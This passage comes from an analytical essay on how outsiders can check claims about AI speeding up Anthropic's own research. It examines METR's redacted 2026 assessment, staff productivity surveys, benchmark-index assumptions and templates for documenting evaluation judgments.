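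METR gives an example of how a gain in speed can differ from a gain in value. Someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. That person has done 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a 3.9-fold gain in speed. But if they would never have built the site without AI, because it wasn't worth the time, the value of their week has barely changed. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think in terms of speed.

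METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Their estimates may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. One problem with the survey is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, excluding its staff and their contacts.

### What Anthropic did next

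The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, followed in April 2026. A summary of it, *Section 2*, gives the results of a new survey of 18 employees, barely more than in February. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic also included examples of where the model fell short of the company's researchers and engineers, which readers can judge for themselves. METR had sent Anthropic its list of disagreements in late March, but these changes may have had other causes.

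Anthropic polled a larger sample about productivity, surveying 130 people on Slack. The median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the meaning of this figure was unclear. Read literally, it could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could put in four hours for every hour they now work. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress.

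The two statements can both be true, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites a formula in which multiplying researchers' output by some factor multiplies the pace of progress by that factor to the power 0.55. By this formula, a real fourfold gain in output would make progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, which is more than double. Anthropic either discounted its employees' estimates or used a different calculation, and it has not published its method.

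Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In his simplest model, a researcher who used to spend a share β of the time coding, and whose other work AI does not speed up, gains a factor of 8^β. Kwa set β at 50% because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, which gives a gain of 2.8. A β of 30% would give 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. The gain is smaller if AI also writes longer code for the same result. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

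Kwa's calculation still depends on an informal poll, but it is much easier to check than the February survey because he published the formula. Readers can put in their own numbers, such as 30% for the share of time Anthropic's researchers spent coding. Anyone who doubts the survey's 0 of 16 has only Anthropic's account of five conversations to go on.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published its next risk report, in August 2026, without an outside review commissioned by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the authority to request one.

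## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic's unreleased models

METR studied both the public and private versions of the August risk report as part of a much larger project on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on November 5, 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. This finding led the AI 2027 forecasters to move their dates, but most of the evidence for it is missing from the public text.

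### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but did accept free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and the amounts its agents had spent on them. It also shared data on past algorithmic efficiency gains, training compute, headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents, as well as staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the best informed at the company on this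 subject, met often with METR's staff, collected data and commented on the analysis.

METR saw far more than any outsider had before, but its access had limits. METR and Anthropic agreed on the scope of the interviews in advance and left out especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted. METR also relied on Anthropic's staff to find and explain the data, so it could more easily notice a wrong number than a missing one.

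Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the three recent models by the code names METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR accepted Anthropic's low-risk finding for Claude Opus 4.6 based on its own tests and the model's uneventful public use, but it had neither kind of evidence for these three models.

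At the end of the assessment, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

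### Turning test scores into a speed

The public text gives several estimates of Anthropic's rate of progress, which rely on judgment to different degrees. The estimate based on the most data uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

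Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions that turn test results into an index. When METR varied one of these assumptions, how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

A small example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose three successive models, released six months apart, solve 50%, 75% and 90% of a benchmark. The distance between them depends on how many tasks sit at each level of difficulty:

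| Assumed distribution of difficulty | Progress from 50% to 75% | Progress from 75% to 90% | Second step compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (a bell curve with heavy tails) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 100% |
| Normal (the ordinary bell curve) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Uniform (equally many at every level) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |

The same three scores show a steady pace in the first row and a marked slowdown in the last. Only the last column is comparable between rows, because each row uses its own units. The choice of units matters most for models near the top of a benchmark, where the newest models usually are.

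METR's estimate also depends on which companies are included, and it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader who sees only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would think 1.4 unlikely, although it comes from a defensible analysis of much the same kind of data.

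### How unreleased models change the slope

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had already given a lower acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Including those models also changed which explanations fit the estimate.

Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue instead that there was one big step, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He was skeptical of this but considered it a valid claim until the internal models appeared on the chart.

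Invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose the index rose by 1 point a month until October 2025. Since then the company has released three models and kept three others to itself:

| Model | Months after October 2025 | Points gained | Predicted by a jump of 4 points and the old pace | Predicted by one faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Public B | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 |
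| Internal X | 9 | 16 | 13 | 15.6 |
| Public C | 10 | 14 | 14 | 17.4 |
| Internal Y | 11 | 20 | 15 | 19.1 |
| Internal Z | 12 | 23 | 16 | 20.8 |

A single jump followed by the old pace fits the three public models perfectly. A straight line from the October level, rising about 1.5 points a month, one and a half times the old pace, fits them less well. For the internal models, the straight line fits better. The jump account is too low by 3, 5 and then 7 points, and these errors grow as they would if the pace itself had changed. The best line through all six models rises about 1.7 points a month.

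Brinsa reports that METR found the same pattern in the real data, where adding the internal models strengthened the case for a sustained speed-up over a single leap. But METR had only three internal models. They are at the end of the trend line, where points have the most influence on the slope, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests that produced their scores. If Anthropic had prepared these models unusually well for the benchmarks in its index, the line would be too steep, and nobody without access could show it.

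METR dated each model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as the others. Mixing these dates with public release dates would distort the apparent pace of progress. Suppose two models are 4 points apart and reached the staff four months apart, a pace of 1 point a month. If an outsider dates the older one by its public release, two months after its internal debut, and the newer one by its internal debut, the pace appears to double to 2 points a month.

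### METR's own estimate

METR's main conclusion is a judgment that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project held this view, but METR reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team.

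METR's final estimate of "around twice" may be its starting figure of 1.9 rounded up, or the two numbers may agree because several large adjustments cancelled out. METR says its estimate of the speed might be too high because its index concentrates on tasks whose results a program can verify, factors other than AI may have contributed more than it allowed for, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It says the estimate might also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, AI was taking over more research tasks, and the index had at times understated growth in real-world impact. The evidence that Anthropic removed also affected the estimate. METR gives its starting and final figures, but not how far each consideration moved the estimate.

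METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to produce one. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is some reason to trust the team, since people who change their minds after seeing evidence are somewhat more believable than people who find what they predicted, but readers still can't check its judgment.

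### How much of it is due to AI

METR then had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted. In METR's view, much of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes besides AI, but AI was behind most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%.

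The 80% figure is a guess, and METR presents it as one. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and both could be right about their own teams.

The AI 2027 forecasters combined the doubling and the 80% share to get a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A 55% share would give about 1.5, and a 95% share would give 1.9. METR's firmer claim is only that AI accounts for a majority, which is true of all three shares, so a forecaster who enters 1.7 into a model is relying on the less firm 80% figure. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

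### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave by far the largest productivity estimate. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power. The poll also fits the other numbers poorly. By the formula Kwa cited, a real twelvefold gain in output would make progress about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), well above even the threefold speedup that would not have surprised METR. Doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times the output.

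METR still wrote that the interviews and surveys, taken together, were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. That is weak evidence of a doubling, because employees' reports of a twelvefold gain would also be consistent with progress at 1.3 or 3 times the usual pace, given how loosely their answers relate to the company's speed. The surveys also deserve little weight because some developers believed they were faster with AI when they were slower.

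### What a reader can check

The numbers fare very differently under the four checks:

| Number | Rerun | Trace | Vary | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index growth, 1.9 times | Partly: a reader can refit a line to points on a chart, but cannot recompute the internal models' scores | Partly: METR describes the method and the alternatives | Partly: METR gives results for other assumptions and other sets of models | Only with access to the models |
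| METR's estimate, about 2 times | No: there is no calculation | Partly: some reasons are public, the most informative evidence is not | No | Only with the same private evidence |
| AI's share, about 80% | No | Barely | A reader can change the share, but has little basis for choosing another | Only with the same private evidence |
| Staff polls, 12 times | Needs the individual votes | Barely: emoji votes come without reasons | No | Only Anthropic can ask its staff again |

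The index passes most of the checks, at least in part, but it covers only well-specified tasks and does not separate AI's contribution from other factors. The 80% figure passes almost none of them, although it matters more to anyone worried about AI improving itself.

METR's claim about the near future is even harder to assess. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR also writes that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. Outsiders have less information than METR had at any of those stages, so their guesses are unlikely to be stable either.

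### "Transparency of evidence"

METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. As a result, METR says, the public cannot easily assess the evidence, reconcile it with other sources and reach its own conclusions. METR acknowledges that the assessment does not achieve "transparency of evidence" and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal for questions this serious.

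This admission is more exact than most about undocumented judgment. The evidence was ambiguous, and honest reviewers can disagree about ambiguous evidence, as METR's own team did. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, a trustworthy reviewer could have reported it. Here, readers need to know how the evidence was weighed, and much of it is redacted.

METR's public text includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR writes that the table or other descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The February risk report, by contrast, did not tell readers that one of the 16 survey answers was Anthropic's own interpretation. But some of METR's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, so its list of gaps is less clear than it wanted.

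### Judging a redaction

METR judges a company's redactions on four criteria: scope, justification, balance and materiality. It has usually made such judgments about a company's own document. In March it read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and summarized the public version's redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But the February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR acknowledges in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

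In November, Anthropic was redacting METR's report instead of its own.

- Scope is how much is missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.
- Justification is the reason given. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR passed this on in Anthropic's words and, as Brinsa notes, did not endorse it.
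- Balance concerns whether the missing parts tilt the picture. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that a stronger case for acceleration lies behind the redactions. That is plausible, but METR also says that much of this evidence was ambiguous, and a reader cannot tell which way it would have moved an impartial judge.
- Materiality is whether the missing parts affect the conclusions. They do, since METR says that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk are among them.

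At least some of the redactions seem both very well justified and highly material. Outsiders can judge the justification only in general terms, because they can't read a redacted paragraph to see whether it would help a competitor.

### The argument over secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call and was still weighing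 the pros and cons.

The safety argument for the redactions has merit. If the hidden pages explain which ways of using AI in research work best, publishing them could speed up every other developer, and METR fears a faster race. But this is a much better reason to withhold training techniques than to withhold how far members of METR's team differed in their estimates or how much weight they gave the interviews, since a competitor would gain little from those details. The commercial argument serves Anthropic's interests and not the public's, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions depend on it alone.

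Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 asking for the full report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to share either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White repeated McCandlish's two reasons and said that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

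Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's proposal answers most of what Anthropic had said, because a roadmap that a committee keeps confidential does not help a competitor unless it leaks, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The committee would need technical advisers to do more than reread METR's conclusions with the gaps filled in. With their help, it could try giving the same evidence to a second group of qualified people, which no outsider can do now, to see whether they also arrive at about 2 and 80%.

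Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if the report could not have existed without them. He also suggested that the US Congress should want to see the whole text and could subpoena Anthropic for it, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. On October 15, three weeks before the report appeared, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access under a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes that arrangement as allowing only limited redactions.

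### Rebuilding the rate from public data

Outsiders without METR's evidence can try to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress from public benchmark scores, but the jump at Mythos Preview dominates those scores. Faster research could explain the jump. Mythos Preview may instead have been a bigger model than the earlier Opus models, in which case the jump came from one unusually large training run and later models might return to the older pace. Anthropic may also have optimized its models more for the benchmarks in its own index, which would raise its scores there above Epoch AI's independent ones.

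METR's finding that growth in training compute did not speed up is directly relevant to the explanation based on model size. METR had Anthropic's compute figures, but outsiders have no reliable ones for recent models, so they have to rely on METR's finding to decide between the two interpretations of the public chart.

Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in output starts from the rise in merged code and uses no benchmarks. Anthropic reported that rise in *When AI builds itself* but warned that it was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Putting 2.5 into the formula used for the staff polls gives 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, which matches AI's part of METR's doubling if AI accounts for 80% of it.

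The agreement deserves only a little weight. If researchers used to spend 30% or 70% of their time on code, instead of the 50% Kwa assumes, the pace would be 1.4 or 2.2. His figure is for the second quarter of 2026, while METR's is for October. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no one else did.

A reader's objection to Kwa's post shows that the most important assumption is that extra code can partly replace other work. Suppose instead that progress needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that researchers spend half their time on each. If AI advances until coding takes no time, they can do twice as much of the other work, so they need only twice as much code. A company that wrote no unneeded code would therefore never more than double its code output. An eightfold rise means either that extra code can partly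 replace other work or that much of the extra code adds little. If much of it adds little, the true gain could be far below 2.5. The count of merged code isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Revenue is public in outline, but its growth can also be misleading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has accelerated.

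Forecasts by well-informed outsiders had mostly been lower than METR's figure. Ryan Greenblatt, whose impressions had fed into the August update of the AI 2027 forecast, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. People working mostly from public data, some of them very careful, had not reached METR's answer, so the private evidence made a real difference to it. That does not show the answer is right.

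### Just under two

METR published a second document on the same day, about Anthropic's August risk report. That report covered the situation on July 15, when Model 2 was new. Mowshowitz noted at the time that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In its public August report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

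The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from these private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 based on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

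The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would take the same sentence to cover 1.2, and would have drawn very different conclusions from "1.97, and possibly more". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

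Whether the threshold had been crossed by October depends on whether it covers the whole acceleration or only AI's part. If it covers the whole acceleration, METR's estimate of about 2 is right at the threshold. If it covers only AI's part, 80% of a doubling gives 1.7, and the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 for AI's part to reach 2. Both figures lie inside the range that would not have surprised METR, so its findings are compatible with either answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

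On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies to expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

The decision is probably cautious, since it puts the stronger safeguards into force without waiting for agreement on the measurements. It also meant Anthropic did not have to say whether its July or October models had doubled the pace, which was the point METR had disputed. An observation can be compared, if imperfectly, with benchmark scores, but the expectation is a forecast about models that do not yet exist. METR has seen some of Anthropic's projections for a future model, but the public has not.

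## What has to be recorded, and what can stand in for the system itself

Readers of METR's November report could not follow all of its judgments or run the models it covered. Better records would help them follow the judgments, but outsiders also need something that can at least partly replace access to the models.

### What the reporting templates leave out

Researchers have proposed several templates for reporting tests of AI systems, and the audit card requires the most information about people. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) want a report to cover who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also want auditors to state their assumptions, the limits of their findings, and why they chose their methods and interpreted scores as they did.

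Few reports contain this much. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested, but 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the auditors. Only 3 reports covered that last topic, mostly by describing contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison. Seven gave some detail about access or resources. None stated when its findings would go out of date, for instance after further training.

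Even a complete audit card describes the audit as a whole, so five auditors who disagreed about the verdict could fill in every part without showing who held which view. The template also lets auditors anonymize their backgrounds and summarize them together, which protects their privacy but makes it harder to trace a judgment to a person.

The card in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is much shorter. It lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives each benchmark with its score, metric and type of prompt. The completed card for OLMo 2, an open model, includes a score of 29.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, but the row has no place for the judge's name. Dhar and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a human evaluation without the criteria, the instructions to the evaluators and the procedure, but a developer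 could record these only in the card's footnotes.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that gathers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For example, a reader can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of math problems, to the exact subset and scoring rule. In 96.5% of cases, however, evaluators left out at least one basic setting that a second tester would need. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organization has reported a score, so there is no other organization's score to compare it with.

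Reuel and colleagues collect only what evaluators are likely to publish anyway, because people have rarely adopted forms that demand extra work. They leave decisions made along the way, such as fixing the protocol, running pilots and changing course mid-run, to other documents like preregistrations (plans filed before data collection). This is sensible for a website that has to be filled automatically, but much of the judgment in a test lies in those decisions.

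For forecasts, Costa gives a minimum list of six items:

- the target, defined precisely enough to measure
- the benchmark, its version, and how scores on different versions compare
- the model, its scaffold and tools, the judge that scored it, and the computing budget
- the data that connect the quantity driving the forecast to the outcome
- the sources, how far they depend on one another, and any independent replications
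- a frozen procedure for testing the forecast against later data

The list's six requirements would have exposed many of the problems with the time-horizon trend. But none of them covers what a forecaster does after the model has produced a date, so the unexplained 2030 in the April 2025 timelines forecast would not have violated the list.

Government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, wrote the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* as joint guidance for outside testers. It covers automated tests and explicitly leaves out "expert capability assessment" and the interpretation of results. It still contains the most useful rule in any of these documents, and that rule doesn't depend on the test being automated. When testers adjust prompts or settings, they should record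 each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and keep a record of the settings they discarded.

| Template | Who made the judgment | Reason | Value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Auditors' expertise and background, possibly anonymized | Yes, for methods and interpretation | No |
| EvalCards | Only the names of outside risk assessors | Only in footnotes | No |
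| Evaluation Cards | Only whether the developer or someone else reported the score | Left to linked documents | No |
| Costa's list | Only the judge that scored the model | No | No |
| International Network's guide | Not among the items to log | Yes, for prompts and settings | Yes, for prompts and settings |

An older proposal, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), deals with the final verdict. It lists ten assumptions that developers rely on when they use tests to argue that present or future models are safe, including that the testers brought out everything the model could do and that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger does. It proposes that developers publish and justify such assumptions and that outside experts review them. METR's objection to Anthropic's February risk report concerned an assumption of this kind, that AI would automate AI research before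 research in other dangerous fields, which the company had never argued for.

### A record for one judgment

None of the templates has an entry for a single judgment. The earlier cases suggest seven items that such an entry needs, because outsiders got stuck wherever one was missing. Here is the entry that the harbor engineer might have written, with some invented details added:

| Item | The engineer's entry | What an outsider can do with it |
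|---|---|---|
| Who | The port's harbor engineer, who did not build the storm model | Find a second person with similar qualifications |
| When | March 3 | Rule out anything learned later |
| Evidence seen | The 40-year storm record and an inspection report showing that the breakwater has sunk 30 cm | Give a second engineer the same material |
| Value before and after | 20% (8 years of 40), then 30% (12 of 40) | Repeat the arithmetic |
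| Reason | In 4 other years, waves came within 30 cm of the top. With today's breakwater, they would have closed the harbor for over a week | Dispute any of the four storms |
| Alternatives rejected | Using only the past 20 years (25%), because the rise from 3 closures to 5 could be chance | Try the alternative |
| What would change it | A repair would bring the forecast back to 20%. Further sinking would mean recounting the storms | Update the forecast |

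The engineer was right about the 20-year alternative. If the 8 closures had fallen at random, the chance of at least 5 landing in the later half would have been more than a third (93/256).

With this entry, the reason determines the size of the adjustment, so anyone can update the forecast. For example, after a year with no closure and no near miss, the forecast becomes 12 of 41, or 29%. The entry also makes disagreement easier to settle. If the second engineer reached about 22% by counting one near miss instead of four (9 of 40), the two disagree about three storms, which they can look up.

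Many adjustments, such as Lifland's in December 2025, aren't accompanied by a count like this. In such cases the person should also write down the smallest and largest adjustments they would have accepted. A wide range would show that the reason they gave only loosely determines the size of the adjustment.

The same items can be recorded for verdicts. Anthropic changed five of its 16 survey answers after talking to the respondents, and a record of each change would have shown whether the respondent or the company supplied the new answer.

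Nobody can record all seven items for every small choice, so it makes sense to vary the choices first and fully document the ones that matter. For example, METR's reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that noise in the task lengths matters much more than a cap on them. The amount of documentation can also depend on the stakes, as in the four levels of earthquake study. Published code records the values of small choices that people make without noticing, but not the reasons for them.

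A written reason may still not be the one that led to the judgment, because people can easily explain a number they reached by feel. Writing the entry on the day of the judgment prevents hindsight from changing the reasons, but people can still deceive themselves about them. The last item in the entry offers a partial test. If the port repairs the breakwater and the engineer keeps the figure at 30%, the breakwater was not the whole reason.

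### Do better reasons go with better forecasts?

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence on whether written reasons are worth reading. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each forecast came with an explanation of at least ten words that the forecaster had written at the time.

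They listed sixty reasoning patterns and predicted whether each would accompany good or bad forecasts. For example, they expected forecasters who looked up how often similar events had happened to do better, and those who reduced a complicated situation to one cause to do worse. A language model scored every explanation on all sixty patterns, and a statistical procedure combined the scores into one. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the harbor stays open, a 20% forecast of closure scores 0.04 and a 30% forecast scores 0.09. They compared the score of each forecast with that of the median forecast from the previous eleven forecasters, so that forecasters were not penalized for hard questions.

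They also had ratings of the explanations by people for part of the data:

| Way of scoring the explanations | Correlation with the accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all explanations | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis software, all explanations | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Language model, explanations that people had rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
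| People, the same explanations | 0.07 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If the scores follow bell curves, the better-explained of two forecasts will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. For two forecasters compared over a season, the correlation of 0.51 means the one with better explanations will be more accurate about 67% of the time, because luck on individual questions partly averages out. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous year was a better predictor, but it isn't available for newcomers.

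Length heavily influenced the people rating explanations. The square root of the word count alone had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings, although length had almost nothing to do with forecast accuracy. Readers who judge a risk report by its length may make the same mistake. In a second, newer data set, however, human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the language model did.

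Karvetski and colleagues also found that the scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones. A reviewer could reasonably treat poor reasoning as a warning, but should be more cautious about treating a polished explanation as a sign of skill. The scores might also stop working if forecasters learned what earns points or had an AI system write their explanations.

The study shows that people who explain themselves well tend to forecast well, but not that making someone write an explanation improves the forecast. The tournament's questions also closed within weeks or months. Nobody has comparable data for forecasts of superhuman coders or for verdicts about unreleased models, where a good explanation may be a better or worse sign of accuracy.

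### Substitutes for access

Several arrangements can restore part of what outsiders lose when they cannot run a model:

| Substitute | Rerun | Trace | Vary | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved model version | For people with access | No | For people with access, including prompts and tools | For people with access |
| Hash published beforehand | Once the author releases the document | Shows that the text existed on a certain date | No | Keeps two teams' answers separate |
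| Second team with the same access | In private | No | In private | Yes |
| Same test on a released model | The method, not the result | No | Prompts, tools and grading, on that model | The method, not the result |
| Evaluators inside the company | In private | As far as they may publish | In private | Only if they make the judgments afresh |

Preserving the version that testers used is the most basic of these, because without it nobody can repeat the test, whatever access they get later. The International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with noticeably different abilities, and that answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A useful archive therefore includes the model's weights along with the software that runs it, the settings, the scaffold and the prompts. However, every extra copy of a dangerous model is one more that someone could steal.

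Outsiders can test a released model themselves. Suppose a developer reports 75% for an unreleased model and 60% for a publicly available one, both under the same published procedure. An outside team follows the procedure on the public model and gets 52%. The developer's score is eight points higher, perhaps because of better prompts. If the gap is also eight points on the unreleased model, the team would have found about 67% for it, and if the gap is proportional, 65%. Either way, the unreleased model's 15-point lead looks real and the 75% looks a little high.

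Such gaps are common. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The comparison is possible only if the developer publishes the tasks, and a gap on an older model may not carry over to a stronger one that needs less help.

### Committing to a document without showing it

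An author who has to keep a document secret for a time can publish its *hash* now and the document later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string, and cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or write a second file with the same string.

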